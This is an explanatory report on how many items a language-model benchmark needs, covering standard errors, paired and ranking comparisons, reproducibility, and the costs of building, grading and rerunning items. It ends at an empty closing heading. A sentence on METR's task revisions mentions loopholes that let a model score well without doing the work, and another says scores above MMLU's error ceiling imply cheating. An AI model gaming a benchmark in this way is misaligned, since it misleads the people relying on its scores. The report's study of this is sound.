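# How many items a language-model benchmark needs: annotation cost, reproducibility and stable conclusions

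## What a benchmark score estimates and when a conclusion is stable

A language-model benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the whole set and publish one number, usually the percentage correct. Buyers use these scores to compare products, and researchers use them to decide whether a new method works. Benchmarks vary widely in size. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic and professional subjects, has at least 100 questions per subject, while HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has 164 problems in total. Small sets cost less to write and rerun, but chance has a larger effect on their scores. The size of that effect can be calculated, and whether it matters depends on what someone wants to conclude.

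An *item* is one question or task plus what is needed to score an answer, often a reference answer that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. For a programming item, it may be a set of tests that the submitted code has to pass. A *grader* checks the model's answer and returns a score, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The benchmark score is the average of these scores over all items. The grader can be a short program, a person, or another language model (a "model judge"). *Annotators* are people who write items, supply or check reference answers, or grade by hand.

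Graders can greatly distort a score. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, changing only the filter that picks the final answer out of the text. The score went from 23.2% to 56.6%. This is one model on one task, but adding items would not have fixed the discrepancy.

### Items as a sample

Someone who reads that a model scored 70% on a 100-item maths test usually wants to know how well the model does maths of that kind, rather than just those hundred problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, formalises this by assuming that the items are random draws from a large, unseen population of similar items. The published score is then an estimate, based on N draws, of p, the share of that population the model would answer correctly.

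The likely size of the error follows from p and N. A randomly drawn item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the mean is p. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent draws add, so the number of correct answers out of N has variance Np(1 − p). Turning that count into a proportion means dividing by N, which divides the variance by N² and leaves p(1 − p)/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score an unlimited supply of similar items would give:

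standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

Since p is unknown, we use the observed score to estimate the standard error. With 70 correct out of 100, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. In a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of the probability lies within 1.96 standard errors of the mean, so the 95% confidence interval is 70 ± 9 points, or about 61% to 79%. If we repeated the test many times with new items, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain p.

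Because N sits under a square root, halving the interval takes four times the items:

| Items (70% correct) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 61.0% to 79.0% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 65.5% to 74.5% |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points | 67.8% to 72.2% |

An interval of 70 ± 1 would take about 8,100 items.

The formula assumes that items are drawn independently, which isn't true of ten questions about the same passage, and the bell-curve approximation needs a reasonable number of items. The formula also assumes scores of 0 or 1. Where graders give partial credit, the observed variance of the item scores should replace p(1 − p). Meta's Llama 3 report used p(1 − p) for fractional scores too, which Miller points out tends to make the intervals too wide. The interval covers only sampling error, so a wrong answer key or a bad extraction filter shifts the score without widening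 the interval.

### Four conclusions that need different amounts of evidence

The interval above is all the evidence required for a claim about one model's score. Whether 61% to 79% is precise enough depends on the use. The whole interval lies just above a pass mark of 60%, but it includes 75%, so it can't be used to decide whether the model has reached that score.

Most published claims concern a difference between two models, and the error in both scores contributes to the error in that difference. Suppose two laboratories test their models on separate sets of 100 items and report 70% and 75%. The standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.3²) = 6.3 points, so the 95% interval for the 5-point gap runs from about −7 to +17. Running both models on the same items reduces the standard error, because an item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and that shared difficulty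 cancels when the analyst subtracts scores item by item. The reduction grows with the correlation between the two models' item scores. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 4.5 points and the interval shrinks to roughly −4 to +14, which still includes zero.

That size of gain seems to be typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is close to the ordinary standard error of a single score. On HumanEval, with accuracy near 50%, a gap must reach about 11 points to be significant at the conventional 5% level without pairing, and about 8 points with it. A benchmark needs more items to have a good chance of detecting a real gap, known as statistical power, than it needs for an observed gap of the same size to be significant.

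A ranking of many models combines many such comparisons. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, test every model against every other in both directions, which takes M(M − 1) tests for M models, or 210 for fifteen. If all fifteen were equally good and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten of the 210 tests would still produce a winner. So they apply a correction that makes each test stricter, then give every model a range of ranks. If a model is convincingly beaten by three of the others and convincingly beats five, its range is fourth to tenth. These ranges can stay wide even on large tests. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used 4,861 items to rank systems that pick the right meaning of a word in context, but it still presents the top of its leaderboard as a band of statistically indistinguishable systems.

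Claims that two models are equally good go wrong most often, because people infer them from not finding a difference, and a small enough benchmark will fail to find any difference. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring the largest gap that would still count as "the same" before running anything, then checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin.

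Singh compares two compressed versions of the same model, which scored 74.28% and 73.70% on the same 1,000 GSM8K items, a gap of 0.58 points that many would call a tie. Between the two versions, 9.1% of items went from right to wrong and 8.5% went the other way. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.24 to +1.34 points. It contains zero, so it does not establish a difference, and it extends below −2, so by the 95% rule it does not establish equality within 2 points either. Singh calculates that the test would have needed 2,730 items for an 80% chance of establishing equality within 2 points, even if the true difference were exactly zero. A 1-point margin would need four times as many. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had a numerical margin declared in advance.

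### Three meanings of reproducibility

Researchers use "reproducible" loosely. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and sorted their subject matter into eight topics. Three meanings are enough for deciding the size of a benchmark: getting the same score from a rerun, reaching the same conclusion on new items, and getting the same labels from new annotators.

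Stability across reruns is the easiest kind to achieve. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against current Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 scored cells, or 97.2%. Companies change the models they host, so careful benchmark developers record the exact version and date. When the version is fixed and grading is automatic, a rerun usually gives a result close to the original.

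None of that is evidence about fresh items. Wang gives a simple case in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and each model always gives the same answer to a given question. Rerunning the test always gives 50 and 52, but each model's count has a standard deviation of 5 questions across different draws of 100. If B really is 2 points better and the models' successes are unrelated, A would still tie or beat B on about four in ten fresh sets of 100, even though the original scores reproduce exactly.

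*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika et al., 2026) describes a competition for AI agents doing industrial maintenance tasks, with 11 public scenarios for development and 11 hidden ones for the final test. In the execution track, the public leader fell from 72.73% on the public scenarios to 45.45% on the hidden ones, equivalent to a drop from 8 out of 11 to 5, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%. Across 13 teams, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13, which is effectively zero.

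This should not all be attributed to the small number of items, because the hidden scenarios involved types of equipment absent from the public ones, and the organisers had entered each team's best public submission, which favours submissions that scored well by luck. Still, the leader's 27-point drop is only about 1.4 standard errors for two separate sets of 11 items, so chance alone could have produced it.

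New items can change models' scores without changing their ranking. *YourBench* (2025) presents a tool that generates test questions from documents and uses it to imitate seven MMLU subjects. The new questions were harder, so the scores differed, but average performance across subjects put the models in exactly the same order. Within single subjects the agreement was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.38. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that rewording questions changed accuracy but mostly preserved the ranking. A claim that a conclusion is stable therefore has to specify whether it concerns the scores or the ranking, and whether the ranking comes from an average over many items or from one small subject, where it is fragile.

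New annotators can overturn a result even when the items and the model's answers stay the same. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which presents a method for having people rate translations, separately measures how far annotators agree with their own earlier ratings and with each other. Agreement between annotators can be very low. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people labelled 90 items, judging among other things whether a scientific question had been "substantially resolved". They chose the same label only 41–44% of the time, and Cohen's κ was 0.17, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study attributes part of this disagreement to how sceptical each reader was about the field, which the labelling instructions did not specify. A new team of annotators would probably have produced a different answer key, which would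 have changed a model's score.

### When the items are the whole target

One objection is that people may not want to generalise beyond a benchmark's items, because those items are what matters. Wang accepts this for a driving-theory test whose questions are public, where the point is to learn those questions, and for important open problems such as P versus NP.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the fixed set as the target when a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, as in an audit of a particular bank of exam questions. In practice, the wording of a claim shows whether the fixed set is its target. "Model B solved more of these 68 problems" is about the items, but most claims people draw from benchmarks go beyond them, such as "Model B is better at mathematics."

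Where the objection holds, the standard error should leave out data noise, the variation that comes from having drawn these items and not others. It should still include prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same item differently on different runs. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, a simple assumption in Miller, a third of the variance is data noise and two thirds is prediction noise. Leaving out data noise would then lower the standard error on 100 items from 5.0 points to 4.1. For a model that always answers a given item the same way, it would lower the standard error to zero.

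The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed the same MMLU scores in two ways. The data covered 15 models, with 100 questions in each of 57 subjects and 100 versions of every prompt. When they counted each graded answer as a separate unit, each model had its own rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the models' possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

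The objection is strongest for open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were open as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which is two problems, and we can accept two checked proofs without an error bar. But each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, so a second run might have solved one or three. The 3% also doesn't estimate the share of open Erdős problems the model could solve, because Bloom picked the 68 from 652 for their interest and difficulty.

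Wang adds that a sample of one is convincing only while success is very improbable, so most such tests end without a success. Once several models solve a few problems each, comparing their totals requires the ordinary statistics again. The list also becomes less useful as its problems are solved. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, notes that the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 included solutions to many of the 68 problems, and published solutions may end up in the training data of later models.

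## How many items benchmarks contain

Older benchmarks often have thousands of multiple-choice questions. Newer ones usually have tens or hundreds of items and test expert knowledge or AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this shift and gives the sizes of several benchmarks. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, has two exams a year with 15 problems each. MLE-bench has 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems to fix, and FrontierMath has about 300 very hard mathematics problems.

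Benchmarks for agents that do research are even smaller. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, uses 40 tasks. It is among the largest of its kind, since PaperBench has 20 tasks, MLAgentBench 13 and RE-Bench 7.

Agent benchmarks that test more routine work tend to be larger. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). *AgBench* (2026) has 60 tasks for agents on personal devices, and *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026) has 153 programming requests for the OpenHarmony operating system. *SQBench* (2026) has 220 workplace tasks, and *AgenticDataBench* (2026) has 344 data-analysis tasks.

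| Benchmark | One item | Items | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research task | 7 | 2024 |
| PaperBench | research paper to replicate | 20 | 2025 |
| AIME | competition mathematics problem | 15 or 30 | yearly (now history) |
| *FIRE-Bench* | scientific finding to rediscover | 40 | 2026 |
| *AgBench* | task on a personal device | 60 | 2026 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | open conjecture | 68 | 2026 |
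| MLE-bench | data-science contest | 75 | 2024 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line task | 89 | 2025 |
| *OpenHarmony Bench* | programming request | 153 | 2026 |
| HumanEval | short Python problem | 164 | 2021 (now history) |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science question | 198 | 2023 (now history) |
| *SQBench* | workplace task | 220 | 2026 |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics problem | about 300 | 2024 (now history) |
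| *AgenticDataBench* | data-analysis task | 344 | 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software problem to fix | 500 | 2024 (now history) |
| MMLU-Pro | ten-option exam question | 12,032 | 2024 (now history) |

The sets marked as history no longer separate the best models well, in most cases because those models score near the maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that the leading systems get almost identical results on HumanEval. GPQA Diamond lasted longer. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* dates its saturation to winter 2025, two years after its release. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* reports that many classic reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding, a group that includes AIME and MMLU-Pro, are also saturated. Even FrontierMath is close to its ceiling, with a best score of 94% by September 2026 according to Benjamin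 Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

OpenAI no longer uses SWE-bench Verified. In the explanation cited by Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI says that many of the tasks that models kept failing had tests that rejected working code, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training.

It is hard to tell how typical the sizes in the table are, because a search for surveys from 2025 and 2026 found no median size for language-model benchmarks. The closest available evidence is the collection of 60 text-based benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues analysed. These range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and a few very large benchmarks skew the distribution, so the mean would be a poor guide to typical size. The collection probably also under-represents small new benchmarks, because the researchers looked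 mainly for highly cited benchmarks and ones that appeared in at least five developers' reports.

They classed 29 of the 60 as highly saturated and found less saturation in larger benchmarks. Part of that relationship follows from how they measure saturation. They divide the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the top models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are well separated. Adding items shrinks the standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

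To reduce this effect, they treat a benchmark of N items as if it had only √N. Suppose the top five models on MMLU-Pro ranged from 90% down to 88%. The index would be 0.80, which is "high" saturation, if we counted √12,032 (about 110) items, but almost zero if we counted all 12,032. When the researchers switched to full item counts, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. The figure of 29 is therefore uncertain. A larger benchmark can still separate models whose scores are close together, as long as its items are sound.

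### Why expert and agent benchmarks are smaller

MMLU collected thousands of questions from existing exams. Models now answer most such questions correctly, so a question that still distinguishes between them usually has to be hard even for specialists, and few people can write or check one. For GPQA, experts tested each other's questions to check, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath's roughly 300 problems. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a legal benchmark for which law students labelled 510 contracts and experienced attorneys reviewed the work.

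Building an agent task means creating a setting for the model to work in, as well as writing a question and an answer. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) distinguishes agent tasks, where the model has to plan, use tools and adapt to produce a finished result, from traditional items, where it takes a single step and a grader compares its output with a fixed answer. A task in *SQBench* comes with written instructions, input files such as spreadsheets or code, limits on time and network access, and scoring rules. The average task in *AgenticDataBench* has 493 MB of data and a 114-line solution, and the full set of 344 tasks took over 1,560 person-hours.

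Running the tasks is expensive too. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* estimates that testing one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees to model providers. Terminal-Bench 2.0 also gives each agent five attempts at every task, for a total of 445 attempts. It still has 89 items, and that number limits what the score reveals about other command-line tasks.

Benchmark makers can add items by generating them. *AgenticDataBench* contains 102 tasks from real work at the Chinese company Ant Group, chosen for variety, and 242 tasks generated to cover a planned list of skills. The generated tasks more than tripled the number of items, but how much evidence they add about real data analysis depends on how closely they resemble the real tasks, which can't be judged from the item count.

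The most realistic tests may have even fewer items. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) predicts that tests of whole jobs may become repeated case studies, and gives the example of Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. A single café provides no variation between items from which to calculate a standard error, so nobody can tell from the result alone how the agent would do with a different café.

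### Small parts inside large totals

The total number of items in a benchmark is the right sample size for claims about its overall score. Authors often also compare models by subject, skill or difficulty, and those comparisons rest on far fewer items. FrontierMath's roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, an average of 13 each, and some categories have fewer than three. LiveBench covers six categories and averages only 55 items per task.

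*SQBench* shows how quickly a respectable total breaks up. Its 220 tasks include:

- 100 tasks on single capabilities, in four categories of 25
- 60 tasks on combined skills, in four categories of 15
- 60 industry tasks, which divide either into three types of 20 or into four industries of 15

If a model gets 70% right and each task is scored right or wrong, the standard error formula gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points on all 220 tasks. The interval widens to about ±18 points for a category of 25 tasks and about ±23 for one of 15, where the formula starts to become unreliable. A chart of scores for finance, industry, healthcare and public administration would therefore show large differences between them even if the model were equally good at all four. *AgBench* divides its 60 tasks into eight categories, an average of 7.5 each.

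Bowyer and colleagues argue that a benchmark's total size cannot justify the usual bell-curve confidence intervals when its parts differ, and that analysts should treat each part separately. This is clearly right for claims about a single part, but it seems too strict for an average over a fixed mix of subjects, because independent errors in the parts partly cancel even when some subjects are harder than others. If the mix changes, the average changes too.

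Items can also cluster in ways that the category sizes don't show. *OpenHarmony Bench* draws its 153 requests from 42 code repositories, and 50 of the requests come with a detailed specification. One repository supplied 19 of those 50, and three repositories together supplied 37. A model that happens to work well with the first repository's code could gain on 19 items at once. The benchmark also has only 23 hard requests, so a claim about hard OpenHarmony programming rests on those 23.

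The same benchmark has 242 automatic checks, because a single request can ask for several behaviours. Checks on one piece of submitted code tend to pass or fail together, for instance when the code doesn't run at all, so using 242 as N, as if the checks were independent, would make the error bars too narrow.

Outsiders may be able to examine even fewer items. Epoch AI publishes the full record of models' work on many benchmarks, but for FrontierMath it shows only the 10 public questions from the February 2025 set. Keeping the rest private protects them from leaking into training data, but it also limits outside readers to checking the grading on a small fraction of the problems.

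### What authors report about their samples

The standard error formula treats items as random draws from a larger population. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how benchmark makers choose items in practice. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Most papers had one main reviewer. Where two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged κ = 0.52, so the percentages are approximate.

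Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling from a defined range of tasks, and 17.1% used it at least in part. Another 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets. The most common approach, which 55.2% used at least in part, was to map out a range of tasks and pick items to cover it. Deliberate selection can represent a subject better than a small random sample. But the standard error then refers to a hypothetical population, and the confidence interval is meaningful only to the extent that the chosen items resemble the ones left out.

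Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, which bans calculators, so its problem-setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Adding a thousand more AIME problems would give a very narrow interval around the score, but the score would still be a poor guide to performance on problems with large, awkward numbers. The same concern applies to the 47.5% of benchmarks whose makers used synthetic examples to enlarge them.

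Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors state the number of items and justify it with a statistical power calculation.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited a different group: papers from 2024 to 2026 that use a model judge to compare systems. Well-known benchmarks that use a model judge include MT-Bench (80 items), Arena-Hard (500) and AlpacaEval 2 (805). Five search queries, fixed in advance, produced a pool of 628 papers. Anand sampled 320 of them, successfully coded 312, and found 227 that reported a relevant comparison. The percentages refer to those 227, although Anand describes the work as an audit of 628 papers.

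A language model coded the papers and had to quote evidence from each one or answer "not stated". A second model from another developer coded the sample again, and a person coded 30 papers without seeing the models' answers. The person agreed with the automated coding 88% of the time, with a κ of 0.73.

By this count, 70.0% of the papers stated how many items they used, 45.8% reported any kind of uncertainty, and 19.8% stated whether they had run the evaluation more than once. The figure for uncertainty is less reliable than the figure for repeated runs, and Anand gives a range of 46–67% for it. The person and the main coding model disagreed about repeated runs in only one of the 30 papers. Even so, 19.8% is probably too high, because it includes papers that repeated a comparison only to swap the order in which the judge saw the answers.

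Bean and colleagues studied papers that introduce benchmarks, while Anand studied papers that compare systems with a model judge and counted any standard deviation, interval or test. The rise from 16.0% in one review to 45.8% in the other is therefore not evidence that practice has improved.

Of the 227 papers, 81 omit the item count, the name of the judge or both, so a reader cannot work out the smallest difference the evaluation could detect. Anand also tested whether better-documented claims hold up better, by comparing 60 reported improvements with a minimum detectable difference measured on MT-Bench. In papers that gave both the item count and the judge's name, 14 of 35 improvements exceeded that threshold, compared with 6 of 25 in the other papers. Anand interprets this as a sign that disclosure goes with more reliable results, but the gap of 16 percentage points has a standard error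 of about 12, so it could easily be chance.

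## What it costs to write, grade and rerun an item

A benchmark's makers pay once to build each item. They write the question, have someone review it, settle on a reference answer and sometimes pay people to attempt the task so that readers can compare models with humans. Running each model and grading its answers costs more money every time. Anyone checking a published result can reuse public items for free but has to pay to run the model and grade its answers again.

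Experts can spend their time building a benchmark or grading answers. Every later test can reuse a reference answer that a lawyer writes, but grading one model's answers helps only that test, and the next team has to hire its own lawyer. The tasks that most need expert judgement are often the ones where an expert has to read each answer, which makes it hard to combine careful annotation with cheap reproduction.

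### The cost formula and a worked example

For a benchmark with N items:

total cost = N × ( building cost + models × answers per item × ( running cost + grading cost ) )

The cost of building is counted per item, and the costs of running and grading are counted per answer. "Answers per item" is the number of times each model attempts the same item, which is often one. The formula leaves out costs that don't grow with N, such as writing instructions for annotators or setting up software.

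Suppose a team is building a test of contract law, with these invented prices:

- $100 to build an item, including the reference answer
- $20 for each extra label, where another lawyer answers the same item independently
- $0.50 to run one model on one item
- $10 for a lawyer to grade one answer
- $30,000 to spend on building

The budget covers 300 items, or 250 if the team pays for one extra label on each. Testing ten models once on 300 items produces 3,000 answers. Running the models costs $1,500, and having lawyers grade the answers costs $30,000, as much as building the whole set. If a program can grade the answers at almost no cost, the test costs about $1,500 in total.

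| | Human grading | Automatic grading |
|---|---|---|
| Building 300 items | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Each round of ten models | $31,500 | $1,500 |
| Total after one round | $61,500 | $31,500 |
| Total after five rounds | $187,500 | $37,500 |

This matters more for benchmarks that people will use often. For a study of a single model, human grading adds $3,000, a tenth of the building budget, and most teams that could afford the items could afford that too. Grading spending on an item reaches its $100 building cost after ten answers if people do the grading, and after 200 if it is automatic.

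A team could also spend the savings on more items. The $61,500 that pays for 300 items and one human-graded round would pay for 585 items and one automatically graded round. For a model that gets 70% right, the extra items narrow the 95% confidence interval from about ±5.2 points to ±3.7. However, automatically graded items often don't test the same skill as human-graded ones, and in those cases the comparison isn't fair.

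### What it has cost to build items

The best-known value quoted for a legal benchmark is Bowyer and colleagues' figure of $2 million for CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) gives this figure as a conservative estimate of the dataset's value. The calculation multiplies 9,283 pages by at least four reviews per page and 5 to 10 minutes per review, at $500 an hour, which comes to between $1.5 million and $3.1 million. At $2 million, each contract would be worth about $3,900 and each of the 13,101 labelled clauses about $150.

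The estimate uses $500 an hour, a billing rate for lawyers at large American firms, but law students did the labelling, so the actual cost may have been lower. At $50 an hour, the same 3,100 to 6,200 hours of reviewing would cost between $155,000 and $310,000. The estimate also omits each student's 70 to 100 hours of training and the time spent writing more than 100 pages of labelling rules. For anyone planning a similar benchmark, the reviewing hours are a better guide than the dollar figure.

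Later benchmarks can reuse CUAD instead of paying to have new contracts labeled. *ContractEval* (2025), which tests whether language models can find risky clauses in commercial contracts, uses CUAD's contracts and labels.

Expert-written questions can be expensive even when they are short. The science benchmark GPQA cost about $100,000, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. That would be roughly $500 for each of the 198 questions in the Diamond subset, although the money also paid for questions outside it.

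Collecting existing questions is cheaper, but someone still has to check them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

Much of the human work on SWE-bench Verified went into screening. The tasks came from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and Django, and the makers kept those that were clearly specified and that a program could check (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Annotators also estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The screening missed faulty tests that OpenAI later found.

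Human baselines can cost more than writing the items. Kwa and colleagues at METR measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate these lengths, they used more than 800 attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, totalling 2,529 hours. Almost all of those hours went on 82 longer tasks, an average of about 31 hours of attempts per task. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on these tasks succeeded, and the researchers calculate a task's length from successful attempts alone.

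METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, according to Lee. At that rate, the 2,529 hours would cost about $126,000, or roughly $1,500 for each of the longer tasks. A benchmark that only compares models with each other doesn't require this expense. The contract-law team would need it only if they wanted to claim that a model does as well as a lawyer.

Baselines cost more for longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, which is too short to challenge newer models. Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs to do it. The METR staff member's essay considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two baselines per task, and puts the expected cost of those 3,200 hours at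 over $1 million. At METR's minimum rate, they would cost $160,000. The essay doesn't break down the larger figure, which implies more than $300 for each hour of successful work. That may be realistic if half the attempts fail and the specialists charge well above the minimum.

METR has saved money by estimating how long some tasks take humans instead of measuring it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's revision of the task set, has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. A consistent error in the estimates for the other 26 would shift the results without widening the confidence intervals, because METR calculates the intervals by resampling tasks and runs.

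When a benchmark has few long tasks, its results also depend heavily on individual tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

Items also need maintenance. In its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The changes to existing tasks mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. Since 68 of the original 170 tasks needed an update or removal within a year, a budget that covers only the first release is probably too small.

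AI could eventually do more of this work, but designing good evaluations still seems hard for it. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score them. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Designing an evaluation is harder than writing one more question in an established format, so this result is little evidence of whether a model could draft contract-law items for a lawyer to check.

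### What it costs to run a test

Even with automatic grading, a rerun can be expensive because of the cost of running the agent. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of one pass through several agent benchmarks in June 2026, using the same agent software with Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) adds estimates for MLE-bench and PaperBench, based on older OpenAI models. The last column below shows the average cost per task.

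| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | One pass | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixes a software problem | 500 | $715–$935 | $1.43–$1.87 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | fixes a problem that involves images | 517 | $641–$2,270 | $1.24–$4.39 |
| GAIA | answers questions using the web and other tools | 165 | $122–$1,305 | $0.74–$7.91 |
| Commit0 | writes a software library | 54 | $64–$674 | $1.19–$12.48 |
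| MLE-bench | enters a data-science contest | 75 | about $5,500 | about $73 |
| PaperBench | replicates a research paper | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 |

The two most expensive benchmarks per task require the agent to run long computations. Each attempt at an MLE-bench contest gets 24 hours on a graphics processor, so one attempt at all 75 contests comes to 1,800 hours and costs about $2,700, excluding model fees. On PaperBench, model fees are about $400 per paper. Grading adds $66 per paper with a small model as judge, which checks the work against more than 400 criteria on average. Many outsiders cannot afford a rerun at these prices, even though no human does the grading.

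Costs vary just as much between models. Claude 5 was the cheapest of the three on SWE-bench Verified and the most expensive on GAIA, where it cost more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5. Models that write out long chains of reasoning cost more because providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1, an early example, cost $2,767 to test on seven benchmarks and produced over 44 million tokens, compared with about 5.5 million for GPT-4o.

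The $0.50 per answer in the contract-law example is plausible but low for a leading model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, divides the total cost of running its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks. In its July 2026 results, strong models cost $0.21 to $2.75 per task. In its September results, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place and cost $3.26 and $7.63 per task, respectively. If all ten models in the example cost $7.63 per answer, a round would cost about $22,900 before grading, so reruns would no longer be cheap even with automatic grading.

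More expensive runs don't reliably score better. Hugging Face compares two agents on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks. One cost $1,577 to run and got 40% right, while the other cost $171 and got 42%. With 300 tasks, a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Large comparisons multiply these prices by the number of models and benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* later reached a total of $46,000 by adding up the same leaderboard's runs after the leaderboard had grown. The two totals agree because they largely cover the same spending, although Hugging Face treats the second as an independent reproduction.

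The $40,000 also paid for only one attempt per task in each configuration. Hugging Face calculates that eight attempts at the same tasks would raise the cost to about $320,000. In the contract-law example, collecting eight answers per item, without adding any items, would cost $12,000 per round with automatic grading and $252,000 with human grading.

Evaluators can cut running costs by stopping some agent runs early. Shi and colleagues train two small programs on records of other agents attempting the same tasks, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. When either program predicts an outcome with enough confidence, it stops the run and records that outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, this ended about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps, and 95% of the predictions were correct. Each agent's score changed by 1.1 points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents stayed almost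 the same. That seems accurate enough for routine checks during development. But if two agents differ by only 1 point, the prediction error would be as large as the difference, and adding items wouldn't necessarily remove it.

Published costs usually leave out staff time. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for their leaderboard, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks. They found that changes to providers' interfaces broke existing agents, and that some providers replaced a model with a different version without notice and kept the same name. An outsider may therefore be unable to repeat the original test, even with enough money.

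### What automatic grading leaves out

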